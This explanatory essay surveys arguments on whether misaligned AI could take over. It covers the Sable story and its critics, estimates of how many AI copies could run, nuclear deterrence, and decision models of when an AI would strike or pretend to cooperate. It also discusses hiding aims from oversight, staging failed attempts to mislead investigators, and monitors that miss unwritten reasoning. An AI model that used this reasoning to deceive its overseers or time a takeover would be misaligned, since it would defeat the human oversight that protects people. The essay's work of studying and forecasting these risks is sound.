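In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that the book assumes the AI would succeed without showing that it would. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Better security could have kept its weights (the numbers that make up the model) inside the company. Laboratories could have checked their customers. Cheap AI monitors could have read its outputs for signs of a plot. The story also depends on people being remarkably incurious, since the company does no real safety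 testing and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

The best defence of the book is that Sable's plan is only an example. An AI that found the laboratories locked would try something else, so blocking one plan does not show that every plan would fail. But if no list of blocked routes can count as evidence of safety, it is hard to see what could. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about the book as a whole in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They are still right that the claim "it will win by means you can't imagine" can't be tested in advance.

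Barnett and colleagues argue, more usefully, that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. Kraus likewise sees no reason to expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to win. If the range is wide, the cavalry comparison applies only to the most powerful systems.

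### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems can do roughly what skilled remote workers do, that they exist in numbers comparable to the human workforce, and that they act together against humans. His argument does not require superhuman intelligence.

Such systems would first need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, a place with servers that humans cannot switch off. They could rent machines through human allies, or fake a data centre's records so that it seemed to be doing its owner's business while it ran the AI systems' work. From there they could buy more computing power and develop weapons. A headquarters might eventually become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries.

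Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AI systems low would not remove the danger, because most of the world's computing power would then not be running AI. One system that broke into enough servers could make many copies of itself with little competition.

The estimate of several hundred million copies comes from a short division. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

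10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 320 million years

If the training took a year, the same machines could run about 320 million copies at once for the following year. If it took four months, they could run nearly a billion copies at once, but the same total number of operations would last only four months.

Measurements of real models can now replace the assumed amount of computation needed to run an AI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, used 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for an hour of human work, or roughly 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is towards the upper end of that range.

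Real hardware can also replace the imagined machines of 2036. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. About half of its computing that year went to research and training. Half of the year-end total is equivalent to 870,000 H100s, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second when running models.

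| Hardware | Cost of a human-speed copy (operations a second) | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training machines for about 2036 | 10¹⁴ (assumed) | 320 million |
| The same machines | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ (GPT-5) | 190 million to 11 billion |
| OpenAI's research and training chips, end of 2025 | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ (GPT-5) | 1.3 million to 75 million |

The number therefore falls if one uses existing machines, and probably rises if one keeps Karnofsky's machines and updates only the running cost. The fall comes entirely from hardware, because the machines Karnofsky had in mind are about 150 times as powerful as OpenAI's research and training chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Four more years at that rate would more than close the gap, so Karnofsky's machines would arrive around 2029 rather than 2036.

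That rate may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that chip production would have to speed up for the growth to continue, and companies already invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI. But most AI computing power is probably outside the leading developers, so one of them could keep expanding its computing power for a while by taking a larger share.

Other estimates fall on either side of these. Epoch AI's own estimate, which combines two ways of comparing tokens with human work, is that the 480,000 chips OpenAI used to serve customers in autumn 2025 could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks the models could handle, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. Scaling that estimate up to the whole fleet at the end of the year gives about 25 million people. The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projects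 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed using 6% of its computing power. That would equal the thinking time of 50 million people.

The worldwide total is larger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that in late 2025 the newest generation of Nvidia chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million copies. The low figure is more relevant here because it applies to requests with very long inputs, which AI agents tend to make. Capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year.

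Twenty-five million workers are half a percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. On these figures, no single developer's systems came close to Karnofsky's premise in 2025, even if they could have done every remote job, which they could not. In a small field such as AI research, however, even the lower estimates give AI workers an overwhelming majority once they can do all the work, because the leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people.

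Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that the number of AI workers matters, as well as how much of their labour goes towards their own goals and, of that, how much goes towards taking power. If 25 million AI workers put 1% of their effort into a takeover without being noticed, that would equal 250,000 full-time conspirators, a large group but far smaller than a civilization. Whether they would work together is a separate question.

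### Beating the best human groups at strategy

A different proposal is to watch one ability, real-world strategy. The threshold is an AI agent that outperforms the best groups of humans at the work of leading chief executives, generals and statesmen. Supporters claim that AI will not threaten humanity's existence before agents match human groups at strategy, and that it probably will soon afterwards. They assume that it takes strategy to turn money, technology and allies into power, so other skills are dangerous mainly when a good strategist uses them.

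The usual milestones include many abilities that don't matter for a takeover. An AI might become a formidable political operator while remaining poor at many ordinary jobs, in which case people waiting for "general" intelligence would get their warning too late. Conversely, a system that improved itself very quickly by doing AI research might learn little about handling people, since it would have hardly dealt with them.

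Strategic ability in this sense includes the means to act. An agent sealed inside a simulation has none, however clever it is, and an agent on a laptop meets the threshold only if it has enough resources to compete with the top human groups. This makes the threshold realistic but too late to serve as a warning, because an agent that has crossed it is already beating its strongest opponents. Getting a warning would require measuring how quickly agents were approaching the threshold.

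The threshold also rises when human groups have AI tools, because the tools help them plan better. Grace makes the same point about skills in general. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had AI art software. An AI agent would still have some advantages over a person with a tool, such as keeping the final goal in view at every step and not having to stop to consult the tool. Grace thinks these advantages matter most in quick, small tasks. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries but won't make better decisions about a house, because anyone buying a house will use a calculator.

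If that is right, human groups could stay roughly level with an AI system in slow contests such as diplomacy while losing fast ones. The best reply is that most tools that help a general would also help an AI agent, so they make humans more capable without necessarily closing the gap. The exceptions are improvements to people themselves, such as brain implants.

### Catastrophe without control

An AI system could do terrible damage even if it failed to take over. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower threshold for this, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough of a lead to put human society at risk of a catastrophe. Sotala counts an event as catastrophic if it seriously harms human well-being around the world and kills at least ten million people. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same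 attack would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not survive to rule.

A takeover doesn't require superintelligence. Sotala describes "crucial capabilities", chiefly biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, any of which might be enough even if the system were mediocre at the rest. The skill at biological attack that would threaten the world depends on how good the world is at biological defence, so there is no fixed threshold for danger. Human-level intelligence is plainly enough if the system has authority over a nuclear arsenal, since anyone with that authority could start a world war.

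The person in the nuclear example is dangerous because they have access to the weapons, so the example shows little about how capable an AI without such access would have to be. Sotala answers that people may give an AI access. A company might release an AI to make money, because of pressure from competitors, or because it trusted the system's values. An AI might also be in charge while officially confined. If its advice to a corporation had never been wrong, no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring it.

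A disaster that killed ten million people would be among the worst in history, but it would not be a takeover, and civilization has recovered from worse. Sotala argues for treating the two together because a catastrophe could disrupt the institutions people need for long-term planning and cooperation, leaving the world less able to contain the next AI that escapes control. A failed takeover attempt would then reduce the advantage a later system needed. It might also frighten governments into defending themselves properly, and Sotala gives no way to tell which effect would be larger.

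### Knowledge, position and resources

Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, and much less because of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. So we should not expect an AI slightly smarter than a person to produce better technology than a whole society does. Even with John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took around 100,000 people several years.

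Grace's objection is strong against the idea of a lone AI genius but does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the chips one company used to serve its customers could run 7 million digital workers, about 70 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. That project also needed uranium and factories, which digital workers would have to get from someone. Grace also concedes that AI systems could probably absorb humanity's written knowledge and coordinate with one another better than people do.

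Her evidence that intelligence brings only modest success is that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Nobody fears that people with high IQs will seize power. But all of those people think at about the same speed and none can copy themselves, so their salaries are weak evidence about systems that differ in both ways. The comparison does show that intelligence is no substitute for money, allies and a position that others recognise.

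An AI system may start with no legal rights and no money of its own, since its owner collects whatever it earns, and people have good reason to distrust it. Grace thinks this could keep AI systems weak for a long time even if they are cleverer than the people who use them, though the corporate adviser Sotala describes would not need wages or rights. The advantage a takeover would need depends here on how freely people give AI systems responsibility. Some expect caution to delay that for decades, while the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would be slow to spread.

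Some tasks, complex ones as well as simple ones like noughts and crosses, also leave little room for improvement. Grace doubts that AI could forecast weather much further ahead than humans do, because small errors in the starting data grow too fast. If politics and war are like the weather in this respect, a superhuman planner's elaborate plans would fail as everyone else's do. But Grace guesses that the tasks that matter leave a lot of room for improvement. Despite the objections, Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely.

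### Nuclear weapons

A takeover by force would have to deal with countries that can retaliate by destroying the attacker's cities. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described this ability to retaliate as the main limit on the power AI could give a state. They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough.

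An attacker has three ways around a nuclear deterrent: destroy all of the weapons at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles. Destroying the weapons means finding every submarine in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, and submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Missing even one would be a disaster, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

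A takeover that depends on finding every target fails if it misses one, so each additional target lowers its chance of success. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an AI system has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 99% chance of finding all ten, it would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one. Real chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet and one good decoy might fool every sensor.

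The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any president would be sure enough to act if an AI system reported that it had located every Chinese weapon. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and recordings of submarine noise. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider an attack on the communications networks more plausible than finding every weapon.

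These arguments are about states and apply only partly to a misaligned AI system. Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values and can't move. An AI system whose copies were spread across data centres in many countries, including the countries it was attacking, would offer no obvious target. It would also lack the moral and political scruples that Winter-Levy cites to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had the bomb. But it would need power stations and chip factories, and a nuclear war would destroy many of them. An AI that wanted to run a working world would have good reason to avoid such a war, which suggests it would try to persuade or infiltrate governments rather than fight them.

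Even complete technological superiority might not bring control. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars the United States lost despite having it. This objection is strongest against a takeover in which the AI system leaves people alive and has to govern them, because a system that aimed only to remove humans would not face that problem.

### Disagreements that could be measured

The dispute over the number of copies is the easiest of these to narrow. Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 to 300 million copies is so wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. The best data come from software tasks. Timing people and models on the same jobs in law, engineering, sales and military planning would show whether software is typical.

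Laboratories that use AI heavily could record what share of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and whether it falls as the models improve. This would test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that thought can replace experiment, at least at current levels of ability. Researchers could test Grace's claim about tools by comparing a team of people assisted by a model with the same model acting alone as an agent on long planning exercises. Kraus's case for defence depends on how often security measures and monitors work against a capable attacker, which hired attackers can measure.

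A navy can measure how often AI-assisted sensors find its own submarines in exercises. But the results would be secret and would not cover countermeasures an enemy had kept in reserve, so outsiders will probably have to keep arguing about the nuclear threshold from physics and incentives.

No present measurement can show whether there are undiscovered decisive technologies that a sufficiently intelligent system could find. The argument from unforeseen methods depends most on this question, so people who agree about every current model can still disagree completely about that argument. The dispute over Sotala's threshold is partly about what to prevent rather than about facts, because it involves choosing whether to count ten million deaths without a takeover as the same kind of failure as a takeover.

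## Whether early misaligned systems would be too weak to win, and whether they would try

Many researchers expect the first misaligned systems to fall well short of the advantage a takeover needs, however large that is. Each AI model is somewhat more capable than the last. On this view, early misaligned systems will be weak and fail visibly, and developers will learn from those failures before anyone builds a stronger system. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a research strategy on this hope. It argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment, so safeguards for correcting course should be a top priority.

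A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure or takeover attempt that could prompt a change of course. On the reassuring view, there will be plenty of warning shots. This requires misaligned systems to be weak when they first appear and also to show their misalignment. But a weak system that can plan has good reason to hide its misalignment, so the first condition makes the second less likely.

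### Good behaviour in weak systems

The dispute over whether misalignment would show is at least ten years old. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt this. Many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, but few reward it for having exactly human goals. Training could therefore make an AI good at deception before it gave the AI human goals.

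A weak system can also behave well without deceit, because it has few options. Suppose developers train an AI to raise customer satisfaction scores. A weak version can do this only by giving better answers, but a strong version with the same goal could also falsify the survey. *Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, discusses whether outwardly nice behaviour in a weak system is likely to carry over to a more powerful form of it, and warns that an experiment on the weak form can't settle this. If the behaviour doesn't carry over, the first system to do anything alarming may already be strong.

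Still, a misaligned AI would mostly gain new options one at a time. It could falsify a survey long before it could defeat a government, and somebody would probably notice the falsification. Companies are also giving AI agents gradually longer and more important jobs, so bad behaviour that grows with ability should cause small failures before large ones. This argument is good for systems that don't hide what they are doing. If a system knows people are watching it, whether it misbehaves early depends on whether it would gain anything by doing so.

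### Acting now or waiting

A misaligned system with lasting goals and a poor chance of winning can try anyway, or it can behave well and try when it is stronger. But its developers may retrain it until it has different goals, or drop it for another model. *Can the AI Afford to Wait?*, a post on the EA Forum, describes this trade-off, which in its simplest form is one comparison. The system should act now if

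p_now > s × p_later

Here p_now is the misaligned system's chance of winning today, p_later is its chance once it is stronger, and s is the chance that its goals survive until then.

Suppose a misaligned system's chance of winning is 5% now and would be 90% later. If its goals have a 3% chance of surviving until then, waiting gives a 0.03 × 0.9 = 2.7% chance of winning, so the system does better to act now. If they have a 30% chance of surviving, waiting gives 27%, so it does better to wait. The two options are equal when the goals' chance of surviving is about 5.6%.

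Frequent retraining and replacement lower s. It drops below 5.6% after five versions if each new version has an even chance of keeping the old goals, and after 28 versions if each has a 90% chance. A company that replaces its models every few months may therefore provoke early attempts, unless the goals pass reliably from one version to the next.

The system also has to choose how long to wait. In this illustration, its chance of winning doubles every year until it levels off at 90%.

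| Years waited | Chance of winning if the goals survive | Overall chance at 60% survival a year | Overall chance at 40% survival a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 90% | 7.0% | 0.9% |

At 60% goal survival, the best time to act is after four years, and at 40% it is immediately. Waiting is better as long as the chance of winning grows proportionally faster than the goals decay. A modest change in how well goals survive training can therefore turn an attempt that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed.

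Nobody knows how well a misaligned system's goals would survive further training. If the system performs well whatever its goals are, training puts no particular pressure on them to change or to stay the same, so they could drift by accident. A system might also learn to manipulate its training to protect its goals. *Can the AI Afford to Wait?* points out that if systems learn to do this before they have any real chance of a takeover, they are under little pressure to hurry.

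*A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* applies similar reasoning to a model that has just finished training and is still going through safety tests. The model expects its developers to turn it into a version with different goals, expects a competitor to train a rival, and can't be sure it is the first of its kind. The post concludes that such a model would probably do best to attempt a takeover even at very poor odds, which would give humans a warning shot.

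The conclusion reverses if later models are likely to share some of the system's goals. Suppose that s is 3%, as in the case above, and that any replacement would also be misaligned, have the same 90% chance of winning, and create a world worth a tenth as much to the first system as its own victory. Waiting is then worth 2.7% + (0.97 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 11.4%, which is more than the 5% from acting now. If developers are about to succeed in aligning the system's successors, the extra term disappears and acting now is again worth more. Progress in alignment could therefore push an already misaligned system towards an early, weak attempt.

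A system may also have better options than either of these, such as offering its developers a settlement.

### When an attempt can fail

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a starker result. In the model, an AI earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running. People shut it down with probability p at each step, and the AI values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before, so a γ near 1 means it is patient. It can submit to this risk indefinitely, or pay a one-off cost C to seize control and run for ever:

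value of cooperating = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of seizing control = γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward the AI loses by fighting. The AI should fight if C is below 48.75 steps' worth of reward. If C is zero, any γ above about 0.91 is enough to favor fighting. Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI with sufficient capability and a long enough time horizon will fight by default.

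Saklakov's model assumes that every attempt succeeds, so it describes only systems that are already far ahead of everyone else. It also makes the choice "now or never", because delay only increases the risk of shutdown. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the odds of success or lowered the cost.

Adding a chance of failure changes both results. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, failure means shutdown, and the cost is zero, seizing control is worth 99q. Strong defences therefore discourage an attempt by lowering q. When the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, the AI needs at least a 51% chance of success before it should fight, so a weak system would rather cooperate, even if its goals conflict completely with those of its makers. More frequent shutdowns encourage an attempt by making cooperation less valuable. If the risk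 is 10% per step, cooperating is worth only about 9.2, and a 9% chance of success is enough.

Waiting can also be the best option. With the risk back at 1%, suppose that q is 60% now and would be 95% in 20 steps. Never fighting is worth 50, fighting now is worth 59, and cooperating for 20 steps before fighting is worth about 80. During those 20 steps the system would behave well, and an outside observer could not tell it from one that would never fight.

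### Systems that misjudge their chances

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an attempted takeover is a rational choice for the AI, so the AI must see some realistic chance of success. A rational system with no chance would not try, so the weakest systems would give no warning unless some of them overestimated their chances.

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that some surely would. (The title refers to a video-game player who charges in before the rest of the team is ready.) In a toy simulation, 1,000 hostile AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need. The right answer is ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attack comes from the most overconfident system, typically after about 3.8 years, when it is nowhere near ready. In a second simulation, developers release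 better models over five years and the preparation time needed falls from ten years to one. The median first attack still comes after 1.7 years, from a system that is 7.6 years too early.

The result depends on having many independent estimates. In the first simulation, each system is as likely to guess too low as too high, so the chance that none of them attacks too early halves with each added system. It is 1 in 8 for three systems and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. titotal expects a large number of varied systems. But copies of one model share its weaknesses and would count as roughly one guess, and only a few companies train the most capable models. The principle is more convincing if successive versions and cheap imitations also count. Most of those would be too weak to do much, so their failed attacks would be the warning shots the argument predicts.

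titotal also found a case in which the first attack came on time. If a takeover initially needs 100 years of preparation and the requirement falls to one year over five decades, even the rash early systems are still preparing when a much better one arrives and wins. Cutting the initial requirement to 70 years brought the premature attacks back.

Readers of *Can the AI Afford to Wait?* disagreed about how rational a barely dangerous system would be. One thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason quite well overall. Another replied that such a system might understand the world but still be confused about its own future versions, because training had never rewarded it for thinking clearly about them. The second view seems plausible for systems whose abilities are as uneven as those of current models. If it is right, a few systems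 would act too soon and others would wait too long.

### The gap between hiding and winning

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares two levels of ability to see how much people could learn before a takeover became possible. Above level X, systems can reliably hide their aims, and at level Y, they could take over. Researchers can study misaligned systems only below X, but what they learn has to work at Y.

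Suppose each generation of models gains ten points on an invented capability scale, and models can reliably hide misalignment from 40 points (X) and win from 80 (Y). The models at 40, 50, 60 and 70 could then hide but not yet win. Developers would see nothing wrong for four generations, and their newest evidence about misalignment would come from models at 30. If X were 70, only one generation would be hidden. If X were above Y, systems could win before they could reliably hide, so developers might still catch a dangerous one in time.

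A wide gap leaves researchers little evidence to learn from, and that evidence may mislead them. A system below X has given itself away, so it differs from the later ones in the respect that matters. Just below X, a researcher who applies a fix and then finds no more scheming can't tell whether the fix removed the scheming or made the system better at hiding it. Training a variety of misaligned systems for study would help, but capable models are expensive, and companies may be in a hurry.

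X and Y both depend on people as well as on the AI systems. Better monitoring raises X, and better defences raise Y. Raising Y alone postpones a takeover but also widens the gap between X and Y, so a society that improved only its defences would gain years in which it learned little about its AI systems' goals.

Greenblatt calls this example relatively pessimistic. It assumes that misaligned systems of different generations are allies, so an early one would be content to let a later one win. Sceptics think it very unlikely that an AI would care only about taking over, identify with models that don't exist yet, and hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The last point is the strongest, because the systems would have to hide their aims in every one of millions of conversations. But a system doesn't have to hide its aims perfectly if developers fail to recognise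 its slips as signs of misalignment.

### Whether the dangerous middle range is narrow

Some researchers expect few warning shots for another reason. They argue that only a narrow range of ability separates systems too weak to do frightening damage from systems strong enough to be sure of taking over. Systems within that range would probably realise that a takeover attempt could fail, and wait.

The claim is much more plausible for some kinds of damage than for others. A system that can conquer a country but not the world may exist only briefly. Embezzling money, blackmailing users or killing a large number of people takes far less ability, as human criminals show. People with this view expect many frightening incidents from systems that are far from able to take over. The remaining worry is that developers will gradually eliminate careless failures until the only misaligned systems left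 are those that wait before acting.

Some badly designed systems might also do serious damage and then defeat themselves. An AI could seize resources without understanding that it runs on a particular machine, and so see no reason to stop someone from unplugging that machine.

How many generations of models fall within the range depends on both its width and the size of the steps between models. On an Elo curve, a side's chance of winning rises from 1% to 95% over about 1,300 points. If each generation gained 100 points, the range would last for about 13 generations, but if each gained 700, it would last for about two. The wide middle range that Barnett and colleagues and Kraus expect therefore depends partly on gradual progress.

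### One attempt at the lethal case

Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that none of this removes the central difficulty. People must get alignment right before AI systems are first able to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. He suggests calling this the Irretrievability Problem. Developers can experiment as much as they like on weaker systems, but those systems have no real opportunity to win. The experiments therefore don't test what a system would do with that opportunity, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't test whether they would run off with a billion.

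Yudkowsky's main example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The probable cause was a valve that let fuel and oxidiser vapours leak and build up during the 11-month flight, so that the engine exploded when it restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test on the ground and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Developers understand the inside of an AI model far less well. Yudkowsky adds that a plan for correcting errors can itself fail. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its battery. It overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update.

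Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that people can learn something from experiments and failures before it. He complained that Yudkowsky often slid from saying that the first critical try has to work to saying that nothing can be learned beforehand. Yudkowsky says he never claimed that nothing could be learned, so their stated positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

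In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith notes that having only one attempt is not frightening in itself. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water gets one attempt at not drinking a deadly poison, and the sip is safe because poison is very unlikely. The moon landing also worked the first time, because engineers had practised in conditions similar enough to the real ones. The worrying claim is that no similar enough practice conditions exist for AI. That claim needs a separate argument, and the most important one is that AI systems may actively work against attempts to learn their motives.

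Carlsmith also doubts that any single AI system has to become capable of taking over alone. He thinks people should aim to prevent this by keeping the rest of civilization strong enough relative to each system. Groups of systems are harder to guard against.

Greenblatt broadly agrees that researchers will probably be able to study systems that are reasonably like the dangerous ones, but warns that the work could easily go badly. So the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still hold for strong ones. If a safety method has a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, and these chances are independent, it has an 81% chance of lasting through the next four generations without correction. At 80% per generation, the chance falls to 41%. The gap between X and Y matters so much here because it sets the number of generations.

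Developers could measure part of this by recording how often a fix found on one model works on its successor. They can't measure the last step, from tests to a real opportunity to take over, in the same way, because an AI capable of taking over is hard to fool with a fake opportunity. We can't infer the size of that step from the Mars Observer or the moon landing. Spacecraft engineers also have an advantage over AI developers, because they know how a test chamber differs from space.

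A system that tries to take over may also get only one attempt, against opponents it has never fought under real conditions. Both armies in a war can face this problem, and one of them usually still wins. Being unable to recover from a defeat therefore raises the stakes for humans but does not show that they would lose. The outcome depends on which side makes the worse mistakes. But humans would have to win every time, unless a failed attempt led them to prevent the next one.

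### What a failed attempt would do

A failed takeover attempt could still kill a great many people, as Sotala's lower threshold for catastrophe allows. In a story by titotal, an AI that is supposed to make perfume tries to engineer a supervirus and kills several thousand people. Even people who think a takeover is impossible therefore have reason to want defences against an attempt, as do those who think a superintelligence would be unbeatable, because the first attacker may be a system that people can beat.

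A system could also mislead investigators by staging a failed attempt. It might let a weak safety technique appear to stop it, so that developers trust the technique in stronger models. Or it might hide copies of itself elsewhere and then fake a failed escape, hoping that a frightened government would halt the rival projects that threatened it. Staging a failure is risky because it reveals that the system is misaligned, so only a system that could predict the human response very well should try it. The possibility matters mainly for how investigators work, since a capable system may have anticipated whatever they conclude from its behaviour.

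The most likely problem is that people would explain a warning away. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say this has already happened with models that tried to escape in laboratory tests. Each incident looked contrived or rare, and when models behaved slightly worse a few months later, people treated it as old news. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it, but an AI company typically retrains a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. A warning that developers can't diagnose may still persuade governments to act, but engineers learn much less from it.

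Societies have reacted both strongly and weakly to large shocks, and when they did act, they often did what somebody had already planned. titotal points to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and to Chernobyl, which helped hold back nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States also responded to the 2001 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. After COVID-19, most governments did not restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory leak remained a possible cause of the pandemic.

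An AI-assisted pandemic would be especially easy to misinterpret. Investigators might never establish where the virus came from, let alone whether an AI had helped design it. Meanwhile, hospitals and governments would be asking AI companies for faster ways to develop a vaccine.

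## What tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about present systems

AI companies already cite their models' weakness as a reason to think they are safe to deploy. In this "inability argument", a developer lists the ways a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, works out what capabilities each would require, and tests whether the system has them. If it lacks the capabilities for all of them, it would fail even if it tried, so the argument doesn't depend on its goals. In effect, the developer claims that the capability margin is well below zero.

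The argument is attractive because it relies on watching a model fail at a task, which is easier than determining the model's goals, something nobody can yet do reliably. But it holds only until a model passes, and the next one may.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early safety argument of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They built five tests of whether a model can get round oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming in real use, and none of the models they tried showed a worrying level of either ability. The inference holds only if the tests are easier than real use and cover every relevant ability. A test can accidentally be harder than real use, for example if it leaves out a tool that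 staff later connect to the model. And a lack of stealth is little evidence about whether a system could do damage openly, faster than anyone can respond.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic applied the argument to Claude Opus 4, a model already in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of sabotage by the model at very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught.

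METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked the case using drafts and non-public evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) breaks it into three general claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
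- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted Anthropic's conclusion. Its main objection was that a model may not need to write down simple misaligned reasoning, so monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, could miss it. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" reasoning, but considered it unlikely, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. The claim about the model's goals therefore also depended partly on its limited abilities, and a single jump in ability could undermine all three claims at once.

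METR also suspected that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, could make Opus 4 reliable at many hour-long software tasks, but judged that this would still be far below the ability that sabotage requires. Agents have since moved closer to that level. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. The task makes the agents look somewhat more capable than they would be at sabotage, because they can keep comparing their copy with the original, while a saboteur gets no such feedback on whether anyone has noticed.

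In February 2026 Anthropic again rated sabotage risk as very low but not negligible, this time for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It hoped to improve its assessments as models got better at subversion. Anthropic also claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from such a model automating research and development. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this related claim.

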